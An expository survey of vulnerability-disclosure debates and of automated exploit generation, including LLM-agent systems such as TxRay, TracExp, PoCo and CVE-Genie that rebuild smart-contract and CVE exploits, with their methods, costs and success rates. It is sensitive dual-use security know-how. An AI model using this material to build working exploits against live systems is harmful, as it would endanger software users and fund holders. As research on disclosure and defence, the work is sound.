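Errata Security reverse-engineered patches a couple of times a month and reported that criminal groups in China and Eastern Europe did the same. Publishing an exploit saves those groups little, perhaps a day's work. This is probably the most common defence of publication, but it applies directly only to skilled attackers. It assumes either that less skilled attackers do little damage or that they would soon get the exploit from the skilled ones.

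Rescorla turned a related question into arithmetic. Suppose a researcher discovers a flaw that nobody else knows about and must decide whether to report it. If the researcher reports it, the vendor publishes a patch, attackers learn of the flaw, and they break into machines that their owners haven't patched. Call the cost of those intrusions C_pub. If the researcher stays silent, perhaps nobody ever finds the flaw again and it costs nothing. But with probability p_r an attacker rediscovers it and exploits it privately, at a cost of C_priv, before it becomes public and incurs C_pub as well. Reporting lowers the expected cost only if

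p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the public phase costs $8 million and the private phase $2 million. Reporting the flaw then costs $8 million for certain, while staying silent has an expected cost of $10 million times the probability of rediscovery, so reporting is cheaper only if rediscovery is more than 80% likely. Rescorla made the model as favourable to disclosure as he could, for instance by assuming that only attackers would ever rediscover the flaw.

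Rescorla then looked at how quickly people were finding vulnerabilities in particular software releases. If the supply were running down, the rate should fall. He could not rule out that the rate was constant, which would suggest a supply so large that two people would seldom find the same flaw. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* did find that the supply was running down in the operating system OpenBSD, although a later analysis with more data found that the decline started later and was slower. The probability of rediscovery may also have changed since. Two companies independently found the same PHP flaws in 2026, and if researchers and attackers now search with similar AI models, rediscovery could be much more likely than it was in the software Rescorla studied, which people searched by hand.

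The model is about whether to report a flaw, and publishing an exploit affects it through C_pub, the cost of the public phase. Rescorla cites Browne and colleagues, who found relatively few intrusions while only a description of a flaw was available and a dramatic increase once there were tools to exploit it. If withholding the exploit halved C_pub in the invented example, to $4 million, reporting the flaw would be worthwhile when rediscovery is more than 67% likely, instead of 80%. On these assumptions, keeping exploits private makes reporting flaws easier to justify. That is a better argument for Culp's position than any he gave, though it depends on how much the exploit increases the damage.

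### Whoever holds a patch counts as armed

Brumley and colleagues argued that defenders should assume attackers are generating exploits from patches, and should treat anyone who has received a patch as having a working exploit. They didn't show that attackers were doing this, but a defence has to hold against what attackers may be able to do.

This is a sensible rule for designing defences, because a vendor wastes some effort by overestimating attackers but may leave most of its customers' machines compromised by underestimating them. Worms such as Slammer had shown that an attacker with a working exploit could reach most vulnerable machines within minutes. The group kept to the rule in 2014, even though it described the technology as still in its infancy.

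The rule becomes a problem when it is used as a forecast. Schneier (2008), in *Reverse-Engineering Exploits from Patches*, passed on the authors' summary, which said that attackers could, "with reasonable chance", produce a working exploit within seconds and, with a worm, compromise all vulnerable machines before most people knew there was a patch. That chance can't be estimated from five selected patches.

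Joe Buck, one of Schneier's readers, thought the authors declared success too easily. He imagined a patch that cuts the number of copies a customer may make of a song from four to three, and argued that the system would report "4" as an exploit because it fails the new check. In fact, the system's last step would reject that input because it breaks no safety rule. Buck did, however, anticipate Flake's distinction between triggering a flaw and exploiting it.

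Deciding whether to publish an exploit requires a different kind of estimate, and the conservative principle can support either choice. If researchers assume that everyone with the patch already has a working exploit, publishing one adds nothing and they may as well release it. If they assume the worst about what novices would do with a published exploit, they should keep it private. The principle protects against complacency in designing an update system, but it can encourage complacency about publication because a generous estimate of what attackers could already do makes the harm from releasing an exploit look smaller.

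### Disguising, locking or speeding up patches

Brumley and colleagues were mainly worried about the hours in which a patch is still spreading. Microsoft staggered its downloads to avoid traffic spikes, and the group cited measurements showing that about 24 hours passed before 80% of the machines had checked for a new patch. An attacker who received the patch early could attack other machines before they had a chance to download it. The group proposed three changes but had doubts about all of them.

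Obfuscation would hide the important change in a patch among many meaningless ones. It would have defeated the group's own system, which depended on a fairly superficial comparison tool. But the group expected a tool that compares what the code does, rather than how it is written, to find the change despite simple obfuscation. They also worried that heavier obfuscation would slow the software down.

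In *Patch obfuscation etc*, Flake called obfuscating patches a "zombie-like" proposal that comes back every few years. He argued that Microsoft's own engineers would struggle to debug the obfuscated code, and that users would lose the freedom to check a patch for backdoors. The vendor would also have to change the obfuscation whenever attackers learned to undo it automatically, but wouldn't know when that had happened because attackers have no reason to announce it.

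Errata Security also expected an arms race, and said users were already complaining about slow and faulty patches. But it still hoped Microsoft was researching the idea for a few critical flaws.

*How Open Should Open Source Be?* (Barth, Li and colleagues, 2011), which shares an author with the 2008 paper, examined a milder form of concealment that Firefox used in practice. Firefox's developers put security fixes into a public code repository before sending the update to users, and relied on the many other changes to hide them. The repository received an average of 38.6 patches a day, and about one patch every three days fixed a vulnerability. However, the patch descriptions cited bug reports, and a patch could be recognised as a security fix if its report was closed to the public. The paper found that an attacker could have identified a new security patch this way on 260 of 300 days.

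Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had begun to disguise its patch descriptions, so the group trained standard machine-learning software to rank patches using the remaining information, such as each patch's author and size. An attacker who read the two highest-ranked patches each day would have added 148 days of exposure over 229 days. Even reading two random patches a day would have added more than two months. The group concluded that hiding further details was unlikely to work and that developers should keep security fixes private until the update is ready. They didn't try to build exploits from the patches, so although an attacker would have known where to look on those days, an attack may not have been possible on all of them.

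The most interesting of the 2008 proposals was to encrypt patches. The vendor would send out the encrypted patch, wait until most machines had it, and then broadcast a 128-bit key. A key that short can reach everyone almost at once, so all users could install the patch before anyone had time to derive an exploit from it. The group admitted that machines that were offline when the key was broadcast would miss it. Users would also have to wait for a fix that was already on their computers, which would be hard to defend if a few attackers were exploiting the flaw in the meantime.

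John Bambenek, a volunteer "handler" who wrote for the SANS Institute's security diary, dismissed secure distribution as "meaningless". He argued in *The Patch Window is Gone* (2008) that it would delay honest users while attackers, who can buy Windows like anyone else, would still get the patches quickly. His point about delay stands, but his point about attackers applies to schemes that try to keep them out with passwords and logins, not to the timed key, which gives everyone access at the same moment.

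Flake's more fundamental objection was that the proposal assumed slow downloads were delaying patching, when as far as he could tell they weren't. Brumley and colleagues had limited their claim to whether people had the opportunity to patch, not whether they took it. Encryption could remove attackers' head start of roughly a day, which matters to someone whose computer installs updates automatically overnight. But it would not have protected the machines that were still unpatched a year later when Culp's worms arrived.

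The third proposal was to spread patches faster through a peer-to-peer network, where computers that have a patch pass it on to others. Flake didn't object to faster distribution. The authors weren't sure it could be fast enough to beat an exploit generator that needs only minutes. One of Schneier's readers thought it absurd to accept security patches from strangers' machines. Another replied that Ubuntu already distributed installation discs this way, and that the recipient's computer checks each piece against a fingerprint from the original source.

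### What the builders of exploit generators published

Brumley and colleagues published their method, their timings and a description of each exploit. All five flaws already had patches, and attackers were already using one of them. The description of the ASPNet_Filter patch nearly reveals the exploit, because it names the character that the old filter overlooked. Their discussion of the work's implications covered what Microsoft should do about patches, but gave no policy for releasing their own generator or exploits.

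Three years later, Avgerinos and colleagues went further by printing every byte of the iwconfig exploit, posting a video of the system producing it, and referring readers to a website for an explanation of every exploit. The iwconfig flaw had been in the public CVE list since 2003. They also named the two programs with previously unknown flaws and the setting through which an attacker could reach each flaw, but didn't print those exploits. They didn't explain why they treated these exploits differently where they presented the results. They remarked that attacks through such settings are mostly "not terribly exciting", which may be why they felt free to name the programs.

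The group explained a disclosure choice only in the 2014 overview. They included a full exploit for acpi_listen and wrote that disclosing it "would do little damage" because attackers can't normally reach the program. In the same article they reported new flaws in four programs that attackers can reach, two for media and two for networks, and named the programs but printed no exploits for them. The pattern suggests a sensible working rule of showing everything when attackers can't reach the target and holding back the details when they can, though the group stated only the first part.

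Even that half is weaker than it looks. A few lines later they pointed out that a program attackers can't reach on one system may be exposed on another. They also noted that the acpi_listen flaw closely resembled a recent one in PHP, so readers could apply what they learned from the harmless example to a more serious target. Naming a vulnerable program can also do harm if readers have their own exploit generators, because it tells them which program to target.

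The 2014 article contains neither an offer to share Mayhem nor a reason for not sharing it. The reason may have been money, but this is a guess, and the group published no such reason. A 2012 patent application, Avgerinos, Brumley and Cha, *Automated Exploit Generation*, assigned the invention to Carnegie Mellon, and a company later entered a version of Mayhem in DARPA's contest. Heelan's stated reason for keeping his code private was that his university owned it, not that it could be misused.

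Brumley later argued for wide access. Writing for the computing association USENIX in 2018, he described a world in which anyone, not just the developer, could check a program's security "using systems like Mayhem". By then the group had run Mayhem on 37,391 Debian programs and found 13,875 new bugs, with 250 exploits that opened a shell, at $21 per exploit. That is a cheap and useful test for a user deciding what to install. But an attacker could get an exploit for the same $21, and the argument for access works only if developers can fix flaws about as fast as strangers can now find them.

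### Did publication increase attacks?

Data on attacks after disclosure were rare when Rescorla wrote, and he named the work of Browne and colleagues as the major exception. They found that the running total of attacks on a flaw grew roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure. At that rate, half of the attacks in the first 100 days come in the first 25, when the fewest people have patched.

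Their other finding, that intrusions jump when tools appear, bears most directly on working exploits. The tools may well have caused the jump, but an easily exploited flaw in popular software attracts both tool-writers and criminals, so attacks might have risen anyway. Sometimes the attack comes first, and somebody captures the exploit and publishes it. To separate these possibilities, a researcher would need flaws that differed only in whether they had a public exploit, or exploits whose publication dates were unrelated to attackers' interest. A fixed deadline like Project Zero's might come close to providing such dates.

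The studies that people usually cite have a different design. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, summarise work by Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), Householder and colleagues (2020), and Charrier and Weiner:

| Study | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Bilge and Dumitraş | Records from 11 million computers, with 18 flaws that attackers used before disclosure | Attacks ran for 312 days on average before disclosure; afterwards their volume rose by up to 100,000 times |
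| Householder and colleagues | 75,807 catalogued flaws, 3,164 of them with public exploit code | Median time to publication of an exploit 2 days, mean 91 days |
| Charrier and Weiner | 138 flaws that became public in 2023 and that attackers exploited | 97 exploited as zero-days; average time to exploit 5 days |

Bilge and Dumitraş give the strongest support to the case against publication. They compared the same flaws before and after disclosure, so differences in how attractive the flaws were can't alone explain the increase. A rise anywhere near 100,000-fold, the top of their range, would also be hard to attribute to chance or an existing trend. But disclosure can bring a description, a patch, press coverage and an exploit at once, and a before-and-after comparison can't show which of these the attackers used. The 312 days support the case for publication, because during that time a few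 attackers were using a flaw that its victims had never heard of.

Householder and colleagues measured when exploits appear, but not what happens afterward. Only about 4% of the flaws had public exploit code. Most of it appeared very soon after disclosure, but some came much later, which raises the mean delay. In Charrier and Weiner's data, attacks on 97 of 138 flaws began before the patch, so an exploit published after the patch can't have started them, though it may have brought in more attackers.

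All such intervals depend on dates that few people record properly. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy assembled open records, as of 3 November 2026, on 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. Where exploitation clearly followed disclosure, the median interval was 298 days, compared with Charrier and Weiner's average of five. Much of the difference comes from how exploitation was dated. Of the 3,756 flaws with a usable exploitation date, 2,401 had only the day a catalogue listed the flaw as exploited, which could be years after the first attack. Direct observations, mostly from decoy computers set up to detect attacks, supplied only 875 of the dates.

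The two researchers also caught an error that could have ruined any study of how publishing exploits affects attacks. In their first measurement, 40% of the "exploitation" dates were actually the dates when someone published an exploit, because one data collector had confused the two. An analyst using those dates would have found attacks starting on the day an exploit appeared, even for flaws that nobody had yet seen attacked.

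Economists have mostly studied disclosure through theory. Mosk writes that Arora and colleagues, among others, assume a probability that somebody finds a flaw instead of measuring it. Mosk used an event that changed that probability. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, while Chinese and Russian firms could not get it. He compared the two groups before and after access began, so that anything affecting both equally would cancel out.

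The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the excluded firms, by about 36 a month each. The extra disclosures could have given attackers many new targets, but the number of exploited flaws didn't change. The share exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%, but this is less informative because the share automatically halves if a firm doubles its disclosures and attackers exploit the same number of flaws as before.

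Mosk's result warrants caution because Anthropic chose the firms, Chinese companies work under different disclosure rules, and Mosk could see when vendors released fixes but not when users installed them. His window of one month, or three months in the comparison with other large firms, would also miss attacks like those of 2001, which came up to a year after the patch. The increase was in disclosed flaws, which vendors kept fixing as fast as before, not in published exploits. An advisory that comes with a fix is close to what Culp asked for, so the result is reassuring about that kind of disclosure but doesn't test Culp's objection to published exploits.

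## Rebuilding an exploit from a seed transaction

Culp wanted researchers not to publish the details of exploits. After an attack on a smart contract, those details are already on the public record, but working out how the attack worked can take hours. On 3 November 2025, attackers began draining Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs as smart contracts on several blockchains. Automated monitors raised alerts within minutes. The earliest analyses wrongly blamed faulty access controls, and the first correct explanation, a rounding error, appeared 2 hours and 44 minutes after the attack began. Other contracts with the same error stayed exposed in the meantime.

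Wang and colleagues built TxRay to shorten that delay. It uses one or more seed transactions to produce a written explanation of the attack and a PoC that reproduces it on a forked chain state. They described it in February 2026 and tested it with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed.

### Attacks that anyone could have made

TxRay only attempts a class of attacks that Wang and colleagues call "anyone-can-take" (ACT). An ACT opportunity exists at a given block if somebody with no special privileges could carry out a sequence of transactions, using only public data and the contracts' ordinary functions, and be certain of the result. The sequence may include other people's transactions, provided the adversary can see them in public and doesn't alter them. It must also achieve one of two things. One is a profit:

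V(after) − V(before) − fees > 0,

where V is the total value of what the adversary's account holds, measured in a single currency. The other is some damage that anyone can verify on the blockchain, such as making an asset permanently unusable.

In the voucher example, the transaction with twenty vouchers passes the profit test, but the one with a single voucher fails because of the fee.

The class includes some trades that exploit no flaw, such as buying a token on one exchange and selling it for more on another. It excludes phishing (which depends on a victim's mistake), stolen keys, frauds by a project's own managers, and attacks that rely on systems outside the blockchain or cross between chains. These exclusions are mostly for practical reasons. When a thief uses a stolen key, for example, the record shows the theft but doesn't contain the key, so nobody could repeat the attack from public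 evidence.

Four alerts that TxRay received in the live test fell outside the class because of these exclusions, and their estimated losses totalled about $41 million.

### From evidence to a tested exploit

Six specialised agents rebuild the exploit, and a coordinating program selects which one runs next. The agents exchange files through a shared folder.

The first agent collects evidence by fetching the seed transaction's trace, the changes in balances and stored data, and the source code of the contracts involved. If no source code is public, it uses the compiled code and whatever a decompiler can recover from it.

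A second agent drafts an explanation. A seed transaction seldom contains the whole attack, because the attacker may have moved funds or set up contracts beforehand, so this agent can have the collector fetch related transactions. For the voucher contract, it would identify twenty refunds of a whole coin each, request the contract's code and find the rounding rule.

A third agent compares each claim in the draft with the evidence and rejects the draft if it skips a step, contradicts the trace or relies on guesses. In the historical test, it typically rejected one draft per attack and never more than four. About 85% of its objections were to speculative wording or details left as "unknown".

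Once an explanation survives, a fourth agent turns it into oracles. Some are hard constraints, which the PoC must satisfy exactly, such as making its profit in the same currency as the real attack. Others are soft constraints, which allow some tolerance, such as making a profit close to the attacker's. A hard constraint for the voucher contract might be that a single refund pays out more than the voucher cost, which an oracle that checks only for profit would not test.

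The fifth agent writes the PoC, using a new account with no connection to the attacker, and the sixth runs it on a copy of the chain at the block of the attack. If the PoC fails an oracle or reuses too much of the original attack, the validator returns it with reasons.

For one attack in January 2026, the system made six passes at the explanation and 18 requests for evidence. The validator then rejected two PoCs. The first relied on a contract that the attacker had left on the blockchain, and the second hadn't recreated the market prices that the attack needed. The third PoC worked, 92 minutes after the system received the alert.

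### The test on 114 past attacks

For the historical test, Wang and colleagues took 120 incidents from DeFiHackLabs, a volunteer collection of PoCs for attacks on decentralised finance (DeFi), the financial services that run on smart contracts. The incidents dated from October 2024 to November 2025, after GPT-5.1's training data ended in September 2024, and the group had switched off web search, so the model couldn't recall or look up the answers. Five frauds by insiders and the theft from the exchange Bybit, which began with a compromised supplier, fell outside the ACT class, leaving 114 incidents.

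TxRay had one attempt at each. It recognised 109 as ACT opportunities, and two professional blockchain security researchers judged that it had explained 105 of them correctly. It produced a working PoC for all 105, or 92.11% of the cases it attempted.

The explanation took a median of 29 minutes and $3.16 in charges for OpenAI's programming interface (API). The PoC took another 11 minutes and $1.25. The dollar figures are estimates from OpenAI's price list and exclude the labour of building the system and the cost of access to old blockchain data. They are still lower than the $21 per exploit that Brumley reported for Mayhem, but Mayhem had to find the flaws itself, while TxRay starts from an attack that has already succeeded.

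The 92% may overstate TxRay's ability, because DeFiHackLabs only includes attacks that a volunteer has reproduced, and the hardest cases may never get in. All 114 attacks therefore already had a public PoC that anyone could download for free. When the group tested those PoCs, 112 worked, seven more than TxRay produced.

However, TxRay's PoCs were better in other ways. Wang and colleagues examined whether each PoC rebuilds the attack from an understanding of the flaw or merely replays the attacker's actions. Three LLM agents inspected each PoC separately and then settled their disagreements. Two of the paper's authors checked a sample of 20 by hand and agreed with the agents every time. The table compares the two sets of PoCs on the 105 attacks that TxRay had explained correctly.

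| Check | TxRay | DeFiHackLabs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs successfully | 105 | 103 |
| Doesn't use the attacker's own contracts or similar leftovers | 104 | 102 |
| Avoids the attacker's addresses | 103 | 77 |
| Avoids constants specific to the attack | 53 | 14 |
| Includes an automatic test of success | 105 | 3 |

The constants are the weak point of these PoCs. An attacker may have spent a long time calculating how much to borrow or how often to repeat a step, and 52 of TxRay's PoCs contain such values. In the voucher case, the equivalent would be a program that buys twenty vouchers because the attacker did, without calculating how many are needed to cover the fee. Such a program may need changes before it works on a similar contract with a different balance.

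TxRay's validator was supposed to reject PoCs containing values designed by the attacker. Such values accounted for about a quarter of its reasons for rejecting drafts, yet half of the PoCs it accepted still contained some. The later inspection may have been stricter, or the validator may have accepted these values when a PoC otherwise worked.

Wang and colleagues sorted the nine failures into four types:

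- In two cases, the system lacked a description of how a contract expected to receive its input, and couldn't make sense of the raw data.
- In two, the seed transaction came from a later part of the attack, such as moving the profits, and the system didn't find the earlier transactions that had set off the flaw.
- In two, it had enough evidence but misunderstood how the contract was supposed to behave.
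- In three, it confused the attack with the contract's normal financial workings, such as a fee on each trade.

One of TxRay's failures was Balancer, an incident that Wang and colleagues use to show how slow and unreliable human analysis can be. TxRay explained it wrongly because the seed didn't include the transaction that triggered the flaw. A more capable model might well fix the two misunderstandings, but it would help less where evidence was missing, unless it was also better at realising what to look for.

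### Two months of live alerts

Solved cases are still an easier test than new ones. From 1 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, Wang and colleagues ran TxRay on attacks as people reported them. A separate program monitored security accounts on X and picked out posts about possible attacks. It gave TxRay only the transaction's identifier and the name of the chain, so that TxRay couldn't copy an explanation from the post.

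Over the 62 days, TxRay received 24 alerts. It correctly rejected the four that were out of scope. Of the other 20, it explained and reproduced 17 (85%), explained two wrongly and missed one. This success rate is somewhat lower than in the historical test, but with only 20 attacks the difference could easily be chance. One of the two attacks it explained wrongly was the theft from Truebit, whose estimated loss of $26.4 million was the largest of the 20. The median time to a PoC was 59 minutes.

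TxRay also finished a PoC for each of the two attacks it had explained wrongly. It derives its oracles from its own explanation, so a PoC can pass them even when both the PoC and the explanation are wrong. The 17 successes are more convincing because human experts checked the explanations separately. A hurried user with no expert to ask would have found it hard to tell the 17 from the other two.

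The original post gave no cause for 15 of the 20 attacks. In 13 of these, an expert later posted a correct explanation in the same thread. TxRay produced a correct explanation before the expert in eight of the 13 (62%), with a lead of 57 minutes to more than two days and a median of about three hours. In two more cases, it finished before the expert but was wrong or had missed the attack. The experts were first in the remaining three, by 15 minutes at most.

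This is a good result for defenders who depend on public posts, but it isn't quite a direct comparison of TxRay's speed with the experts'. The timestamps show only when an explanation became public. An analyst may understand an attack and tell the affected project long before posting about it, or may be asleep when the alert comes in. TxRay also doesn't detect attacks itself, so it depended on people to notice each one first.

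Wang and colleagues then ran two simpler systems on the same 24 alerts, each a single agent with all of TxRay's tools, including those for fetching traces and testing code. The first was given only the definition of an ACT opportunity, the required outputs and a description of the tools, and it reproduced five of the 20 attacks. The second was also given condensed versions of the instructions for TxRay's six specialists, and it reproduced ten, compared with 17 for TxRay.

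Someone with the same model and tools but no carefully designed workflow would have got less than a third as many exploits. The comparison doesn't show why dividing the work helped. Independent checking may have caught errors that a single agent would have missed, but several agents with repeated rounds of review may also have used more computation, and Wang and colleagues give no costs for the simpler versions. They also ran each version only once per attack.

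### Copying an attack before it takes effect

A transaction usually waits in a public pool for a few seconds before it enters a block. Anyone who sees a profitable transaction there can submit a copy and pay to have it go first, which is called front-running. If the original is an attack, a thief can front-run it to take the money before the attacker does, and a defender can front-run it to return the money. A trading bot once accidentally front-ran an attack on a project called Punk Protocol, and the bot's operator returned the funds.

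Automatic imitation of this kind predates LLM agents. *The Blockchain Imitation Game* (Qin, Livshits and colleagues, 2023) presented APE, a system that copies pending transactions without analysing their purpose. APE runs the transaction on a private copy of the chain, traces where the profit goes and tries to redirect it. Traders often protect themselves with contracts that accept calls only from their owner, so a plain copy of the transaction fails. When that happens, APE makes its own version of the contract without the parts that block it. It then checks on the private copy of the chain that the imitation would be profitable.

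APE took 0.07 seconds on average, at a time when Ethereum added a block about every 13.3 seconds. Run on a year of past transactions, it could have copied 35 known DeFi attacks, 13 on Ethereum and 22 on BNB Smart Chain. But Qin and colleagues stress that it can't create a new attack, because it needs somebody else's transaction as a template.

A second system, STING, was designed for defence. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Your Exploit is Mine*, noted that most attacks take several transactions and that only the last one makes an obvious profit. STING traces the earlier transactions, identifies the contracts the attacker deployed and builds its own versions of them to collect the money first. Because it examines only the attacker's contracts, it doesn't need to know what the flaw in the victim's contract is. It would have intercepted all the stolen funds in 54 of 62 real attacks, compared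 with 12 for a general-purpose copying program.

Those 54 rescues are hypothetical and depend on another program spotting the attack while it is still pending. An attacker could avoid the public pool by sending the transaction privately to whoever assembles the block. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that attackers hadn't yet adapted to STING, and expected an arms race once they did.

Wang and colleagues compared TxRay with STING and APE on 32 Ethereum attacks from August 2021 to July 2022. TxRay reproduced all 32, and STING covered 27. APE covered 10 of the 29 attacks that were large enough to appear in its published results. The paper reports that TxRay improved coverage by 15.6% over STING and 65.5% over APE, but these are differences in percentage points. TxRay covered about 19% more attacks than STING.

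The perfect score may overstate the model's ability, because GPT-5.1 may have remembered the answers. The attacks took place before its training data ended, and people had written about many of them in detail. Neither APE nor STING was open source, so the group couldn't run them on newer attacks instead. They read all of the model's recorded reasoning to confirm that it had worked from the evidence. That would catch a model that gave the answer at once, but it could miss one that used a half-remembered explanation to decide where to look and then cited real evidence for it. TxRay's scores of 92% and 85% on newer attacks are more reliable.

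The five attacks that only TxRay covered also include a puzzling case, the $624 million theft from the Ronin network. That theft is usually attributed to stolen keys, which the ACT definition excludes, and the group left another theft out of this comparison for that reason.

The bigger problem is that APE and STING were designed to finish while the attack was pending, whereas TxRay worked from a completed attack with no deadline. Ethereum now adds a block about every 12 seconds. At the live test's median of 59 minutes, nearly 300 blocks would pass before TxRay had a PoC, and the original attacker would already have the money. Leaving out the explanation wouldn't save enough time, because the PoC stage alone took a median of 11 minutes, or more than 50 blocks. Most of the delay comes from the model's reasoning, since fetching data or running a test usually takes only a second or two.

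Wang and colleagues accept that this rules out copying an attack within the same block, unless someone can delay the original transaction. But an hour may be fast enough to protect other contracts with the same flaw, or to attack them. In the Balancer attack, similar contracts were still exposed when the first correct explanation appeared, almost three hours after the attack began.

### Reconstructing an attack without explaining it

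In January 2026, a few weeks before TxRay, Su and colleagues published TracExp, a system that produces a PoC without trying to identify the flaw. It translates what the attacker's contracts did into readable code and checks whether running that code moves the money again.

Most of the translation happens before the LLM is involved. TracExp picks out the instructions that belong to the attacker's own contracts, which reduces the number it must analyse by a factor of 21, and converts them into simplified code. A trace records every pass through a loop separately, so TracExp also looks for repeated sequences and merges them into a loop. Twenty voucher refunds would become a loop that runs one refund twenty times. The LLM, GPT-5 in the main experiment, then fills in a standard PoC template. If the result doesn't run or doesn't reproduce the profit, the system reports the likely error and the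 model tries again.

| | TxRay | TracExp |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence the user supplies | One or more seed transactions | All the attack's transactions |
| Explanation of the flaw | Yes | No |
| Main test of the PoC | Oracles written for each attack | Whether the profit recurs |
| Past attacks reproduced | 105 of 114 | 164 of 321 |
| Typical cost of model use | $3.16 + $1.25 (medians) | $0.07 (mean) |
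| Typical time | 29 + 11 minutes (medians) | 4.3 minutes (mean) |

TracExp reproduced 164 of 321 attacks, or 51%. Su and colleagues report PoCs for 93% of the attacks, "with 58.78% being directly verifiable". The 93% refers to the 300 cases in which the system produced readable code. The code compiled in 279 of these, and the 58.78% is the share of those 279 in which it reproduced the attack.

This is well below TxRay's 92%, but the tests differed too much for a direct comparison. Su and colleagues included 145 attacks that had no public PoC, which may have been harder or less well documented. Their success rate was similar for attacks with and without a public PoC, which is some evidence that the model wasn't reproducing PoCs from its training data. Their cost per attack was also about one-sixtieth of TxRay's. TracExp reproduced 30 of the 38 attacks in a smaller set that took less work to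 analyse.

Compiled PoCs failed most often because the user's input left out part of what the attacker did. In about 60% of these failures, a preparatory transaction was missing, so the PoC started from the wrong conditions. TxRay looks for such transactions itself, which probably accounts for much of the extra time and money it takes. It doesn't always find them, as the Balancer case shows.

A failed PoC from TracExp can still save an expert a lot of work. Su and colleagues tried to repair twenty by hand, ten that didn't compile and ten that ran but didn't reproduce the attack. The compilation errors took about 5 minutes each and the others about 20, and they fixed all except those where the testing software couldn't fetch data from the blockchain. The 51% therefore understates how useful the system is to somebody who can debug this kind of code, but anyone else would be left with a program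 that doesn't work.

To test their system, Su and colleagues also anonymously submitted 33 of its PoCs to DeFiHackLabs, a collection maintained by volunteers, for attacks that had none. These made up 38% of all contributions in August 2025 and earned them a $900 bounty. Wang and colleagues later used the same collection as the community standard for judging TxRay. The periods the two studies cover overlap by ten months, so some of the community PoCs in that comparison may have been machine-generated.

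## Reproducing a known exploit and discovering a new one

TxRay and TracExp both start from the record of a successful attack. Other agents start with less, sometimes only a target. Researchers call all of this exploit generation, but the tasks differ greatly, as the voucher contract shows.

| What the agent is given | In the voucher example | What it still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| A completed attack | The transaction with twenty refunds | Why the attack worked and how to rebuild it |
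| A written finding | An auditor's note that refunds round up | How to prove the harm with working code |
| A public vulnerability entry | A notice that one version mishandles refunds | Often the exact cause, plus how to set up the vulnerable version |
| A target that somebody has already exploited | The contract's address and a block number | What the flaw is and how to exploit it |
| A target with no known flaw | One address among thousands | Whether there is anything to find |

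The order is only approximate, since a public entry that links to a working PoC can be more helpful than an auditor's terse note.

An agent's success with a clue doesn't show that it would succeed without one, because the clue may have replaced the hardest part of the search. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports that hints raised one agent's exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7% on EVMbench, a smart-contract test that OpenAI and two partners released in February 2026. Even knowing that a flaw exists helps, because the agent can keep looking when a contract seems safe instead of having to decide when to give up.

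### From an auditor's description

*PoCo* (Andersson, Hobbelhagen and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent for auditors who have found a flaw and need a PoC to prove it. The agent receives the contract's code and the auditor's description of the flaw, and does not search for flaws itself. The group tested it on 23 vulnerabilities from public audit reports, after removing any PoC code from the descriptions. They used three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's o3 and the open model GLM 4.6), with one run per vulnerability and a limit of $3 per run.

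A PoC counted as correct if it worked on the vulnerable code and at least one of its checks failed on the developers' patched version. Brumley and colleagues set a similar pair of conditions in 2008, but they used the patch to build the exploit, while PoCo had no access to the patch.

In 50 of the 69 runs, PoCo produced a PoC that compiled and passed its own tests. Comparison with the patch showed that 32 were correct and 12 were not. The other six no longer compiled against the patched code, but the group checked them by hand and found them correct. So about a quarter of the PoCs that seemed to work didn't demonstrate the flaw in the report.

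The audit reports were public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. But memorization alone can't explain the results, because the same models produced only three correct PoCs when they had to write the code in a single attempt.

The amount of detail in the auditor's description also matters. Andersson and colleagues ran PoCo with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on three versions of the description for each of nine vulnerabilities. It produced one correct PoC from short summaries of about 30 words, three from explanations of about 200 words, and five from step-by-step accounts of about 460 words. These are single runs on a few cases, and in one case the agent succeeded with both shorter versions but failed with the longest because it tried to reproduce an exact number from the account. For another vulnerability in the main test, the description left out the essential detail, and the agent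 demonstrated a different problem with all three models. PoCo's score therefore depends partly on how well the reports were written.

The difficulty of the target also matters. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt to Pwn*, told five models where the flaw was and asked for an exploit. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded on 67.3% of a set of simple teaching examples but on only four of 38 contracts from real attacks. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each succeeded on one of the 38. Some of the successes stopped short of theft. In one case, the model's exploit created tokens out of nothing, which was enough to pass the test oracle, while the human expert's version also sold them.

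### From a public vulnerability entry

CVE entries are written to tell people what to update, and many contain little about how to exploit the flaw. *CVE-Genie* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that starts from an entry's identifier. The agents collect the patch and any advisories the entry links to, install the vulnerable version of the software, write an exploit and then write a program to verify it.

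The group ran the system on 841 entries from June 2024 to May 2025, all for software with public source code. Its two models, o3 and o4-mini, were trained on data from before that period. With up to three tries at each entry, CVE-Genie reproduced 428 of the flaws (51%) at an average cost of $2.77. In an earlier study that Ullah and colleagues cite, 43 security specialists spent 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux flaws, or about ten hours per flaw. Those were all memory flaws, which may be harder to reproduce than the mix in the newer test.

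The 51% is probably an underestimate. The group checked 50 recorded successes and 50 recorded failures by hand. All the successes were genuine, but 12 of the failures contained a correct exploit that the system had rejected.

About half of the entries already came with a PoC or exploit details. The published percentages imply that CVE-Genie reproduced about 54% of the flaws with a PoC and 48% of those without. The gap varied widely between kinds of flaw. For one class that lets an attacker get past a login, for example, the system reproduced every case with a PoC and only 36% of the others.

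Ullah and colleagues also retested the system on 15 flaws that it could reproduce reliably, this time withholding some of the information. It reproduced 10 without the patch, 11 without the advisory and PoC, and 9 with only the short public description. They had chosen easy cases, so 9 out of 15 isn't the success rate to expect from descriptions in general.

Halvar Flake would have called some of these exploits triggers, because for many memory flaws the verifier looked for a crash report and didn't test whether an attacker could take control. This objection doesn't apply when the crash itself is the harm.

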